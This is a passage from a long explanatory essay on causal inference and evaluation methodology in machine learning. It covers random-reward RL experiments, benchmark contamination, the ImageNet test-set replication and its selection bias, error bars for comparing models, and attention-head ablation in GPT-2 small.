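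But this experiment also needed a placebo. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the same project, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. So some of the 15-point gain from the Python opening may have come from changing the default prompt rather than from the code.

In another test, Shao and colleagues removed the habit of writing code by giving no reward to any answer containing the word "python". The format reward then stopped improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as expected if its earlier gains came from more code. The incorrect reward still raised the model's MATH-500 score by as much as before, so at least one of the uninformative rewards could work without more code.

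To test the effect of clipping, the researchers removed it in three ways. They switched it off in one, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch and never reached the clipping limit. Each method has different side effects, so a result shared by all three would be less likely to come from a side effect. With clipping, random rewards added about 21 points. Without it, they produced no reliable improvement, though runs varied greatly and some improved a lot by chance.

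Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, ran the same kind of comparison on the same model and found nearly the opposite. Their runs without clipping often improved, while some with clipping got worse. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of words, and they calculated that the ordinary updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They concluded that clipping could not be the cause of the higher scores.

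The calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment, because even a small push can add up over hundreds of steps if it always goes in the same direction. The ordinary updates under random rewards have no consistent direction and tend to cancel out.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the effect of changing the algorithm. Under random rewards, two algorithms without GRPO's shortcuts left Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance flat, as theory predicts, while GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another. They also gave GRPO a simple problem with two equally good choices, and it drifted towards whichever had been more likely at the start. GRPO therefore does seem to reinforce what a model was already likely to do, but whether this improves the model's maths varies from run to run.

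### Had the model seen the questions?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data had included MATH-500 problems and their solutions. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
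| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown only the first 60% of each problem's text. This is hard to explain except by memorization. The ability disappeared on the two problem sets from 2025, which are too recent to have been in its training data.

Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards raised the score on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, all the rewards except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so 10.2 points is about three questions.

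A model can remember test questions without that memory causing its higher scores. To test whether memory was the cause, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily, but random rewards gave at most small and unstable improvements. They concluded that contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, was the main reason random rewards had raised scores on MATH-500.

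The new problems also differed from MATH-500 in being long calculations with decimal answers rather than varied problems stated in words. The model so rarely got an answer exactly right that Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers, but they defined the random reward as either 0 or 1. The two conditions therefore differed in how finely they graded answers as well as in whether the grades depended on accuracy. A closer placebo would have shuffled the partial-credit scores among the answers.

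Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside the model. As training with uninformative rewards continued, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probabilities to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probabilities to the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. These results fit the idea that training helped Qwen retrieve answers it had already stored. But for much of their analysis, they treated a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Any successful training would produce such questions, whether or not the model had memorised them.

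The best evidence that contamination doesn't fully explain the higher scores comes from Mao and colleagues. They took copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training and trained them further on computer-generated school arithmetic, so the model could not have memorised the questions. One copy started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards. Four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, far too large an increase to be measurement error.

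This copy had the largest gain of twelve taken from the later stage of OLMo-2's training. The average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this copy's gain of 26.8, and only three of the twelve gained more than 10 points. The experiment shows that random rewards can greatly improve a model's performance on questions it has never seen, but not that they usually do. The later stage included training material aimed at particular tasks, so the model may have practised similar problems.

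### A starting score that was too low

A gain can also look large because the score before training was underestimated. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised evaluations of the same models. In most of the papers, the reported score before training was much too low. Some models' scores after training were lower than a proper evaluation would have given them before it.

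For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of Shao and colleagues' paper, puts the difference at about 15 points, 49.4% against 64.3%. With the higher starting score, the gain from random rewards shrinks to

70.8 − 64.3 = 6.5 points

and the gain from correct rewards shrinks to 14.2 points. The format reward would have made the model slightly worse. Halfway through its 300 training steps, the model with random rewards had reached only 65.0%.

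Wu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the chat template that Qwen's developers provide, which wraps each question in the markers of a conversation. The base model had never trained on conversations, and the template lowered its score considerably. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model learning to handle the template, and an evaluator could have achieved the same gain by removing it.

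Chandak and colleagues admit that some of their comparisons aren't completely fair, because Qwen's official evaluation gives the model a few worked examples first, while many of the papers test it without any. They argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than a few worked examples do.

A low starting score affects the gain from every reward equally, so the 7.7-point difference between correct and random rewards stays the same. This is a practical advantage of a placebo over a before-and-after comparison. Training did raise the score under those test conditions, but the low starting score weakens the claim that the gain represents better reasoning, which is a matter of construct validity.

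### Whether stronger models benefit more

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. In their experiments, random rewards raised the score of a version of Llama that had been trained on a stronger model's answers. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, although it may also have seen the test questions. They concluded that contamination was not the explanation. But they also report signs of contamination in both the original Llama and the stronger model, so Llama's gain can't rule contamination out. Shao and colleagues also found that the small Qwen model did improve with random rewards, but more slowly.

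The mathematical argument behind the proposal is about how much harm random rewards do. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct. If every reward were right, the correct answers would receive a total push, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

n(G − n) / G

Chen and colleagues show that random rewards lose, on average, n(G − n) / G of this push, where G is the total number of answers and n is the number of correct ones. They point out that the loss shrinks as a model goes from getting half its answers right to nearly all of them. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct.

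But random rewards always remove all of the push towards correct answers that correct rewards would have given, so the average push is zero for strong and weak models alike. The argument can explain why training is steadier for strong models, because their random swings are also smaller, but some other mechanism is needed to explain why their scores go up.

Mao and colleagues tested the role of the model more directly. They stored one set of answers with random rewards attached and trained two copies of OLMo-2 on it, one taken from later in the model's training than the other. The later copy gained 13.7 points on average, and the earlier copy gained 2.9. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the copies themselves and not from how many correct answers happened to get a reward. The result supports a broader version of Chen and colleagues' idea, that a model's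 existing abilities matter, but it doesn't support the specific mechanism they propose.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues used strings of random characters and words as training questions. When the usual instruction to solve a maths problem preceded these strings, OLMo-2's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never went above 23%. The instruction seems to be enough, at least in some runs, for such training to bring out an ability the model already has.

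### Which explanations survive

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens existing habits | Shao and colleagues found reliable gains only with clipping; GRPO favoured the likelier of two equal choices | Chen and colleagues saw gains without clipping | Disputed |
| The model writes more code | Format rewards stopped working when code earned no reward | Incorrect rewards still worked; an irrelevant prompt also raised scores | Part of the story for Qwen |
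| The model had memorised the questions | Qwen completed most MATH-500 problems; random rewards gave no steady gain on new arithmetic | OLMo-2 improved on generated problems | Plausible for Qwen on MATH-500, but not for every case |
| The starting score was too low | A standard evaluation gives 64.3% instead of 49.4% | About 6.5 points remain | Explains much of the size of the gain |
| Stronger models benefit | A later copy of OLMo-2 gained more from identical answers and rewards | The proposed mechanism predicts steadier training, not higher scores | Survives in a broader form |
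| Chance differences between runs | Identical set-ups produced both large gains and losses | Some individual gains are too large to be measurement error | Survives, and makes the other tests harder to read |

Gupta and Joshi consider clipping, contamination and model strength, and conclude that the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. They do agree that a model's existing tendencies can matter more than the reward. *Mirage or Method?* supports a similar view with experiments on several models and tasks. It finds that surprising results like this one depend on whether the model could already solve the problems within a few attempts.

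Several of the explanations could be true together. A memorised answer is also highly probable, so clipping would tend to make it more so. If the chat template had kept the model from giving such answers, the starting score would have been too low as well. Wu and colleagues think this happened in Qwen. It may be a mistake to ask which of these was the real cause, as it would be to ask whether the match or the dry leaves caused a forest fire.

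A better experiment would train the same model on old and new problems of the same type, with and without clipping, and repeat each of the four combinations many times. If clipping worked by strengthening memorised answers, it would raise scores on the old problems much more than on the new ones.

### Comparing training methods fairly

Machine learning researchers knew about this kind of mistake long before anyone tried random rewards. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that papers often failed to identify where their improvements came from, crediting a new design when the real cause was better tuning of settings such as the learning rate. In one example, an old type of language model outperformed a series of supposedly better ones once researchers had tuned it equally well.

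Unequal tuning can make a new method look better than an older one when it isn't. Suppose a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a team tries 20 equally good settings of the new method and reports the best score, that score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. If the team runs an equally good older method only once, the new one will appear about 3.7 points better. The team should give both methods the same number of attempts and choose settings on different questions from the ones used for the reported scores.

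A fair comparison also requires the same amount of training for each method. In an ablation, removing one component may also shorten the training or change the batch size, and the comparison then measures the combined effect of these changes. Replacing the component with an uninformative version, such as random rewards, avoids this problem.

A language model's score can change with the seed, the number that sets a computer's random choices in training and testing. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine finished models with 20 seeds each and found that scores on AIME 2024 could vary by up to 15 points. Moving one model between computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points. Several small models reported to have improved through reinforcement learning scored within the range of chance variation for the model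 they started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten test runs on small sets of questions like AIME 2024.

Testing one trained model ten times measures that model more precisely but still covers only one training run. With Mao and colleagues' most responsive copy of OLMo-2, scores jumped in half the runs. If a team compares two equally good methods that both behave like this, with one run of each, there is a one in four chance that only the new method's score will jump and the team will report a large improvement. With three runs of each, the chance that scores jump in all of the new method's runs and none of the other method's is 1 in 64.

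Reporting the best run makes the problem worse. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs must have gained only about 0.4 points on average. The best run shows what is possible, but the average is a better guide to what to expect from repeating the training.

More runs of one model can't show whether a method works on others. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Models from one family share much of their training data, so they may also share contamination and habits such as writing code. Ten successful experiments on Qwen models could all have the same flaw, and then they wouldn't support each other as Campbell and Stanley's five differently flawed studies do. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family, using questions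 newer than the models, and including random and format rewards as controls.

Mao and colleagues trained a copy of OLMo-2 taken from the end of its general training, when it could solve 2.5% of the arithmetic problems they had generated. Random rewards raised its score by an average of 4.3 points over eight runs. Correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points over four runs, and the lowest-scoring of those runs reached 61.5%. For that model and those problems, neither memorised questions nor training in general can explain the difference, so the information in the answer key must have caused most of the gain.

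## A second ImageNet test set: random sampling and the drop in accuracy

The experiments with random rewards compared models by their scores on fixed sets of questions. People usually take such a score as a sign of how well a model would do on new, similar questions. Whether that is justified depends on how the questions were chosen, which random assignment doesn't address. In 2019, researchers tested this for ImageNet, the best-known benchmark in image recognition, by building a second test set that followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set.

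### Two uses of chance

A study can use chance to pick its units (random sampling), to assign their treatments (random assignment), for both, or for neither. The table shows which conclusions each case supports.

| | Random assignment | No random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The average effect of the treatment in the whole population | What the population is like and how groups within it differ, but not why |
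| No random sampling | The average effect on the units in the study | What these units are like; anything about causes or other units needs further argument |

The polio trial belongs in the lower left cell, because the vaccine was assigned at random but only among children whose parents had volunteered them. A good opinion poll belongs in the upper right. A benchmark score would belong there too if its items were a random sample of the items people care about.

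In that case, it is easy to calculate how far the score is likely to be from the model's accuracy on the whole population. Each item scores 1 or 0, so if the model gets a proportion p right, the variance of a single item is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

About 95% of the time, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. The examples below include SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

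| Test | Items | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 50% | 9.1 | ±17.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60% | 2.2 | ±4.3 |
| New ImageNet test set | 10,000 | 72.2% | 0.4 | ±0.9 |
| Old ImageNet test set | 50,000 | 82.9% | 0.2 | ±0.3 |

These margins cover only the chance variation from drawing a random sample from a stated population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explicitly assumes that the questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". If questions come in groups, the usual formula gives too small a standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

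The choice of population can matter even more. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examines a score that combines MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with other benchmarks. In the same data, MMLU contributed 9.0% of the variance in that score when the analysis treated individual questions as the sample, and 86.7% when it treated whole subjects as the sample.

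### Rebuilding the test

ImageNet's creators gathered photos from Flickr and other sites, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge them. Each worker saw a grid of photos and selected the ones that showed a given object, such as a goldfish or a throne. The creators kept photos that a convincing majority had selected. For most of the next decade, researchers tuned and compared their models on the same 50,000 test photos.

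Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected more Flickr photos from a similar period to the original test set and gave Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions as before. They picked ten new photos for each of the 1,000 categories. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the old photos to 72.2% on the new ones. The accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

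Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Writing "old population" for all the photos that the original procedure could have produced, and "new population" for those that theirs could have produced, the drop is

(old score − accuracy on old population) + (accuracy on old population − accuracy on new population) + (accuracy on new population − new score)

The last part is sampling error. With 10,000 photos, it is at most about one point either way, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

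The first part is overfitting to the old test set. When researchers try many versions of a model and keep whichever scores best, the version they keep will partly fit the quirks of those particular photos. The middle part covers two rival explanations, that the new photos are harder to recognise or that the new selection differs from the old one in some other way.

A random split would have separated overfitting from both of these. If ImageNet's creators had collected twice as many photos and published a randomly chosen half, the two halves would have differed only by chance. Any gap in accuracy too large to be chance years later would have been due to publication and everything researchers did with the published half. This would have been random assignment with photos as the units. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden half, so they had to imitate the original selection process and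 hope that the imitation was close.

### What the ranking showed

Overfitting should be worse in later models, because they had been through more rounds of tuning on the same photos. If tuning had inflated the scores, later models should have lost some of their advantage over earlier models when tested on new photos. In an extreme case, ten years of apparent progress would have disappeared.

The ranking hardly changed. The best model led AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old photos and by 28.2 on the new ones. Across all the models, a straight line fitted the results well:

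new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new test. Recht and colleagues found a larger gain, 1.69 points for each point on the old test, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images that researchers had probably tuned their models on even more.

Harder photos would produce a slope above 1. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each photo has a difficulty, each model has a skill, and accuracy follows the bell curve. Making the photos harder by a fixed amount might lower one model's accuracy from 84.1% to 72.6% and a better model's only from 97.7% to 94.5%, because fewer photos are borderline for the better model.

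Recht and colleagues point out that the ranking would also have survived if tuning had inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount. The evidence therefore rules out overfitting that grew enough to account for the field's progress, but not a constant amount of overfitting.

They also had direct evidence that selection mattered. For each photo they calculated a selection frequency, the proportion of workers who had selected it as showing the right object. From the same pool of candidates, they made three test sets:

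| How they chose the photos | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old test set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Any photo with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contained correctly labelled photos, yet accuracy varied by 14 points. The drop in the first row was puzzling because the old photos averaged 0.71, so the matched photos should have been slightly easier, if anything. By this measure, harder photos did not explain the drop.

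### How matching on a noisy measure went wrong

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the mistake. A photo's true selection frequency is the proportion of workers who would select it if an unlimited number were asked. Recht and colleagues had only about ten workers per photo, so each measured frequency was partly due to chance. These chance errors average out to zero over all photos, but not over photos chosen because of their measured frequencies.

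For example, suppose photos are either clear, so every worker selects them, or doubtful, so each worker selects them with a probability of one half. The old test set has 160 clear photos and 40 doubtful ones, while the unfiltered pool of new candidates has 200 clear and 800 doubtful. Two workers judge each photo. Of the doubtful photos, a quarter will get two selections, half will get one, and a quarter will get none. The researcher then draws new photos at random from the pool so that the new set has the same numbers of photos with two, one and no selections as the old set.

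| Workers who selected the photo | Old test set | Pool | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 160 clear, 10 doubtful | 200 clear, 200 doubtful | 85 clear, 85 doubtful |
| One | 20 doubtful | 400 doubtful | 20 doubtful |
| Neither | 10 doubtful | 200 doubtful | 10 doubtful |

On these readings the two sets look identical, with an average selection frequency of 90%. But the new set has 85 clear photos where the old one has 160. If fresh workers judged both sets, the old photos would average 90% again and the new ones

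(85 × 1 + 115 × 0.5) / 200 = 71%

Suppose a model recognises 90% of clear photos and 50% of doubtful ones. If 80% of the photos in the old test set are clear, but only 42.5% of those in the new one are, its accuracy is 82% on the old set and 67% on the new one. The different mix of photos produces this 15-point drop without any overfitting.

This is regression to the mean, as with Campbell and Stanley's pupils. When most images in a pool are doubtful, a perfect reading is often luck and tends not to recur. Perfect readings in the old set are usually accurate because its creators had already filtered the images.

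Ten workers would nearly eliminate the problem in this example, since a doubtful photo would get a perfect reading only once in 1,024 times. Real photos range gradually from clear to doubtful, so ten workers can't separate them as well. Engstrom and colleagues show that, in a simple model of that situation, the new set is a blend in which a share n/(n + k) has the old set's frequencies and the remaining k/(n + k) has the unfiltered pool's. Here n is the number of workers per photo, and k depends on how spread out the true frequencies are. If k is 4, the pool's share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with 40.

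Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 new workers about each photo, mixing old and new photos in the same grids. The old photos averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new photos trailed by 4.5 points after appearing to lead by 2. Both averages were higher than before, probably because the researchers had screened their workers more carefully. But the workers couldn't tell which photos were old, so better screening is unlikely to have caused the difference.

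The original data contained signs of the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per photo instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise caused the drop.

They estimated how much of the drop this explained in three steps, starting from an average of 11.7 points:

1. They reweighted the new photos to match the old ones on the 40 new readings. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points, which left a gap of 5.7.
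2. Forty readings are still noisy, so some bias remained. They estimated it with the jackknife, a method that leaves out one reading at a time and tracks how the answer changes. The gap fell to 4.6.
3. They fitted a statistical model of the true frequencies behind the noisy readings and used those for the matching. The gap fell to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

On the last estimate, 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop came from the mismatch in selection frequency. Overfitting may explain some of the other 3.6. Some workers also select more photos than others whatever they see, which adds noise that the correction doesn't allow for. A third possible explanation is that the old photos had satisfied two groups of workers, years apart, while the new ones had satisfied only the later group. Engstrom and colleagues could not divide the 3.6 points among these explanations.

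The correction also weakened one argument against overfitting. The slope in their analysis fell from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so it was no longer clear that a one-point gain on the old test came with a gain of more than one point on the new one. The gain on the new test was still about one point, which suggests that overfitting grew little, if at all, over the years.

"Harder" here means harder for the models. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues asked trained people to label photos from both sets. On object categories, people were 4 percentage points more accurate than the best model on the old photos and 11 points more accurate on the new ones.

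Shadish and colleagues' preference for design over adjustment fits this case well. Recht and colleagues identified the right rival explanation, but they adjusted for it with an imperfect measurement. The adjustment made the problem look solved while leaving most of it in place.

### Language-model benchmarks since then

Builders of language model benchmarks seldom sample at random. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 of these benchmarks and found that 17.1% used some random sampling and 7.0% used only random sampling. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Many benchmarks reuse whatever is available, such as school exams. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME contestants can't use calculators, so the problems have convenient numbers, and a model's score on them wouldn't predict how it handles problems with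 awkward numbers.

Benchmark scoring can also differ from how work is judged in real projects. METR (2026) warns against assuming that a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified could resolve 60% of real open-source issues, partly because an automatic grader checks the benchmark, while human maintainers decide what to accept in real projects.

Contamination, which Wu and colleagues suspected in Qwen, is a cruder form of overfitting than the one Recht and colleagues looked for. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have had only general training, on 20 benchmarks. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and one question, and the software let the model keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write out other test questions and their answers word for word. It reproduced 96% of the coding problems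 in HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in one, and 80% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K.

The paper then rescored every model with its leaked items marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. The best of the others, Hy3-preview-Base, fell only from 79.9 to 78.6. This rule assumes that a model could not have solved any leaked item without having seen it, which is surely too harsh, since it cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to under 4%. If every model could have solved about two-thirds of the leaked items it got right, ERNIE would still be roughly level with Hy3, so the new ranking is uncertain even though the leak certainly happened.

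Newly written items are a better check, provided they are no harder than the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) followed Recht and colleagues' example and commissioned 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

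Zhang and colleagues tested whether the new problems were harder. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes and 4.1 old ones. When other people tried to spot the one new problem among five, they succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues also matched the two sets on the size of the answers, which can be read off exactly, so this matching could not go wrong the way the ImageNet matching did.

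When new test items come from a yearly competition, researchers can use contestants' scores to compare the difficulty of different years. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) did this for the AIME and found that many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than their 2025 results would predict. The difference was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous competition, as one would expect if it came from well-known problems appearing in the training data.

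A newly written test question can still be familiar to a model. Balunovic and colleagues found that 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 were already online in a similar form. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists other ways this can happen, such as a model having been trained on the source used to write the question, or on so many questions of one type that it can skip the intended reasoning.

The ImageNet problem still arises when researchers alter old test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results on 89 coding tasks before and after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Familiarity with the original tasks would explain the drops, but so would the altered tasks being harder, and the better model stayed ahead. Another of the paper's results is harder to explain without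 familiarity. On 9 of 63 tasks from a different benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be rules from the hidden tests that were not in its instructions, while its predecessor did so on one.

### Comparing two models

Two models that answer the same questions give a more precise comparison than their separate margins suggest, because some questions are hard for both. Suppose model A gets 310 of 500 questions right and model B gets 290, a gap of 4 points. Treating the scores as independent gives the gap a standard error of

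√( 0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 500 ) = 3.1 points

so the gap could easily be chance. Now suppose that only A was right on 35 questions and only B on 15. The other 450 questions contribute nothing to the gap, as with the matching answers in the name audits. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each question, which here gives

√( (50/500 − 0.04²) / 500 ) = 1.4 points

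The 95% interval for the gap is then 1.3 to 6.7 points, so chance in the choice of questions is no longer a plausible explanation.

Even so, reported errors may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too low. If the 1.4-point error were 40% too low, the correct value would be 2.3 points and the interval would include zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that the choice of prompt, contamination and minor differences in procedure can each matter as much as a small gap between models.

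Rankings often change less than scores when a test is rebuilt. *YourBench* (2025) describes rebuilding seven MMLU subjects with machine-written questions. The new questions were harder, but eight models ranked in the same order by average score. For individual subjects, the old and new scores agreed much less, with a correlation of 0.38. Leaks can change a ranking when they favour one model, as they may have done for ERNIE.

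A clear gap between two models on the same uncontaminated questions therefore supports the claim that one is better at questions like those. It doesn't show why, because models usually differ in several ways at once, as in the name audits. The comparison belongs in the right-hand column of the table however many questions the benchmark has.

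## Removing an attention head: when an ablation supports a causal claim

An ablation removes only one part of a single model, whereas two finished models usually differ in many ways. If the model copies words less well after the ablation, the missing part may have done the copying, but the decline alone doesn't prove it.

Attention heads are a common target of ablation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. An attention head moves information between these lists. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, with 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how this model completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". They found a few heads that carry the name "Mary" to the end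 of the sentence, where the model needs it to predict the next word. Zero-ablation replaces every number in a head's output with zero, so nothing from the head reaches the rest of the network.

### Almost an ideal experiment

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that the usual difficulties of causal research are almost reversed in a neural network. Researchers know every connection, can set any value and can read all the others at once. As in the name audits, they can see both potential outcomes for each prompt, and there is no noncompliance or dropout. But the individual values have no obvious meaning, so it isn't clear which groups of them to treat as one part.

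In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) removed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn. The main task was to continue a repeated list, such as completing "river chair apple stone. river chair apple" with "stone". This is a minimal test of the ability of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Huang wrote 200 prompts, used half of them to pick the five heads whose removal did the most harm, and measured those heads' effects on the other half.

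### Removing the wrong thing

Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The layer joins the 12 outputs into a row of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection. McCormick (2025) explains that this matrix contains a separate smaller matrix for each head, so

layer output = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z₁₂W₁₂

where z₁ is the first head's output and W₁ is its own matrix. Each of these matrices spreads one head's 64 numbers across all 768 numbers of the layer output. To remove the first head, a programmer has to set z₁ to zero before the multiplication. It is easy to zero the first 64 numbers of the layer output instead, but those numbers contain a little of every head.

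Two heads with one number each are enough to show the difference. Suppose head A produces 3, head B produces 2, and the projection calculates

first output = A + 2B = 7

second output = 4A + B = 14

Removing only A's contribution leaves outputs of 4 and 2. Setting the first output to zero instead leaves 0 and 14, which deletes the 4 units that B contributed to that output and keeps 12 of the 15 units that A contributed in total.

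Huang found this mistake in existing code. The effects the faulty code gave for the 144 heads had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two methods had none of their top five heads in common. Two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would share none of their top five about 84% of the time, so the faulty method was little better than ranking the heads at random.

This is a failure of construct validity, like the sugar in Fisher's teacups, because the treatment was not the one named in the claim. A comparison with randomly chosen heads might not have exposed the error, since removing the most harmful slices of the layer output would probably also have done more damage than removing random slices. Huang's code checks the intervention itself by confirming that only the chosen head's numbers are zero when they enter the projection.

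### Floors and ceilings

An ablation can also seem harmless because accuracy doesn't reflect the damage. Huang used simple sums as a second task, and GPT-2 small got none of them right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where accuracy would show a large loss but might miss a smaller one. If the model gives the right word a probability of 60% and its next choice 10%, removing a head could cut the 60% to 40% without changing the model's answer.

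Huang therefore measured the natural log of the probability the model gave the right answer. This averaged −0.83 for copying (a probability of about 44%) and −7.44 for sums (about 0.06%), so both could still fall. On prompts not used to choose the heads, removing one of the five heads lowered the log probability for copying by 0.412 on average. Since e^(−0.412) is about 0.66, the right word typically lost about a third of its probability.

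Log-probability also has a ceiling, because it hardly rises once a model is nearly certain. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the difference between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for a particular wrong one. But if a model strongly favours the wrong answer, damage that makes it less sure of everything will look like an improvement on this measure. They recommend calculating several measures and checking whether the results agree.

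### Would any head have done?

Removing any attention head might make GPT-2 small worse at copying. To test this, Huang compared removing the five selected heads with removing 1,000 random sets of five, and with removing 1,000 sets of other heads from the same layers.

| Heads, removed one at a time | Average loss in log-probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
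| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of sets) |
| Five others from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of sets) |

The layers mattered because three of the selected heads were in the first layer and one was in the second. Every later layer builds on the first, so removing any head there might have been unusually harmful. Removing a set of either kind never did as much harm as removing the selected heads, which gives a p-value of 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

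Measuring the effects on fresh prompts guarded against regression to the mean, though chance had little influence on which heads made the top five. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the prompts, with a correlation of 0.974. With such a stable ranking, the top five were almost certain to have larger effects than randomly chosen heads. The comparison shows that some heads reliably matter more than others, but it doesn't show why.

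The number of random sets also matters. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) used the same kind of control but drew only five random sets for each number of heads removed, which gives a much rougher estimate of the range of results that removing arbitrary heads could produce.

A random head may also be a weak comparison because its output is smaller, so removing it disturbs the network less. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes a stricter control for an image model. The control adds a disturbance of the same size and in the same place as the ablation, but unrelated to what the removed part computed. A researcher can also repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends.

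### A specific role or general disruption

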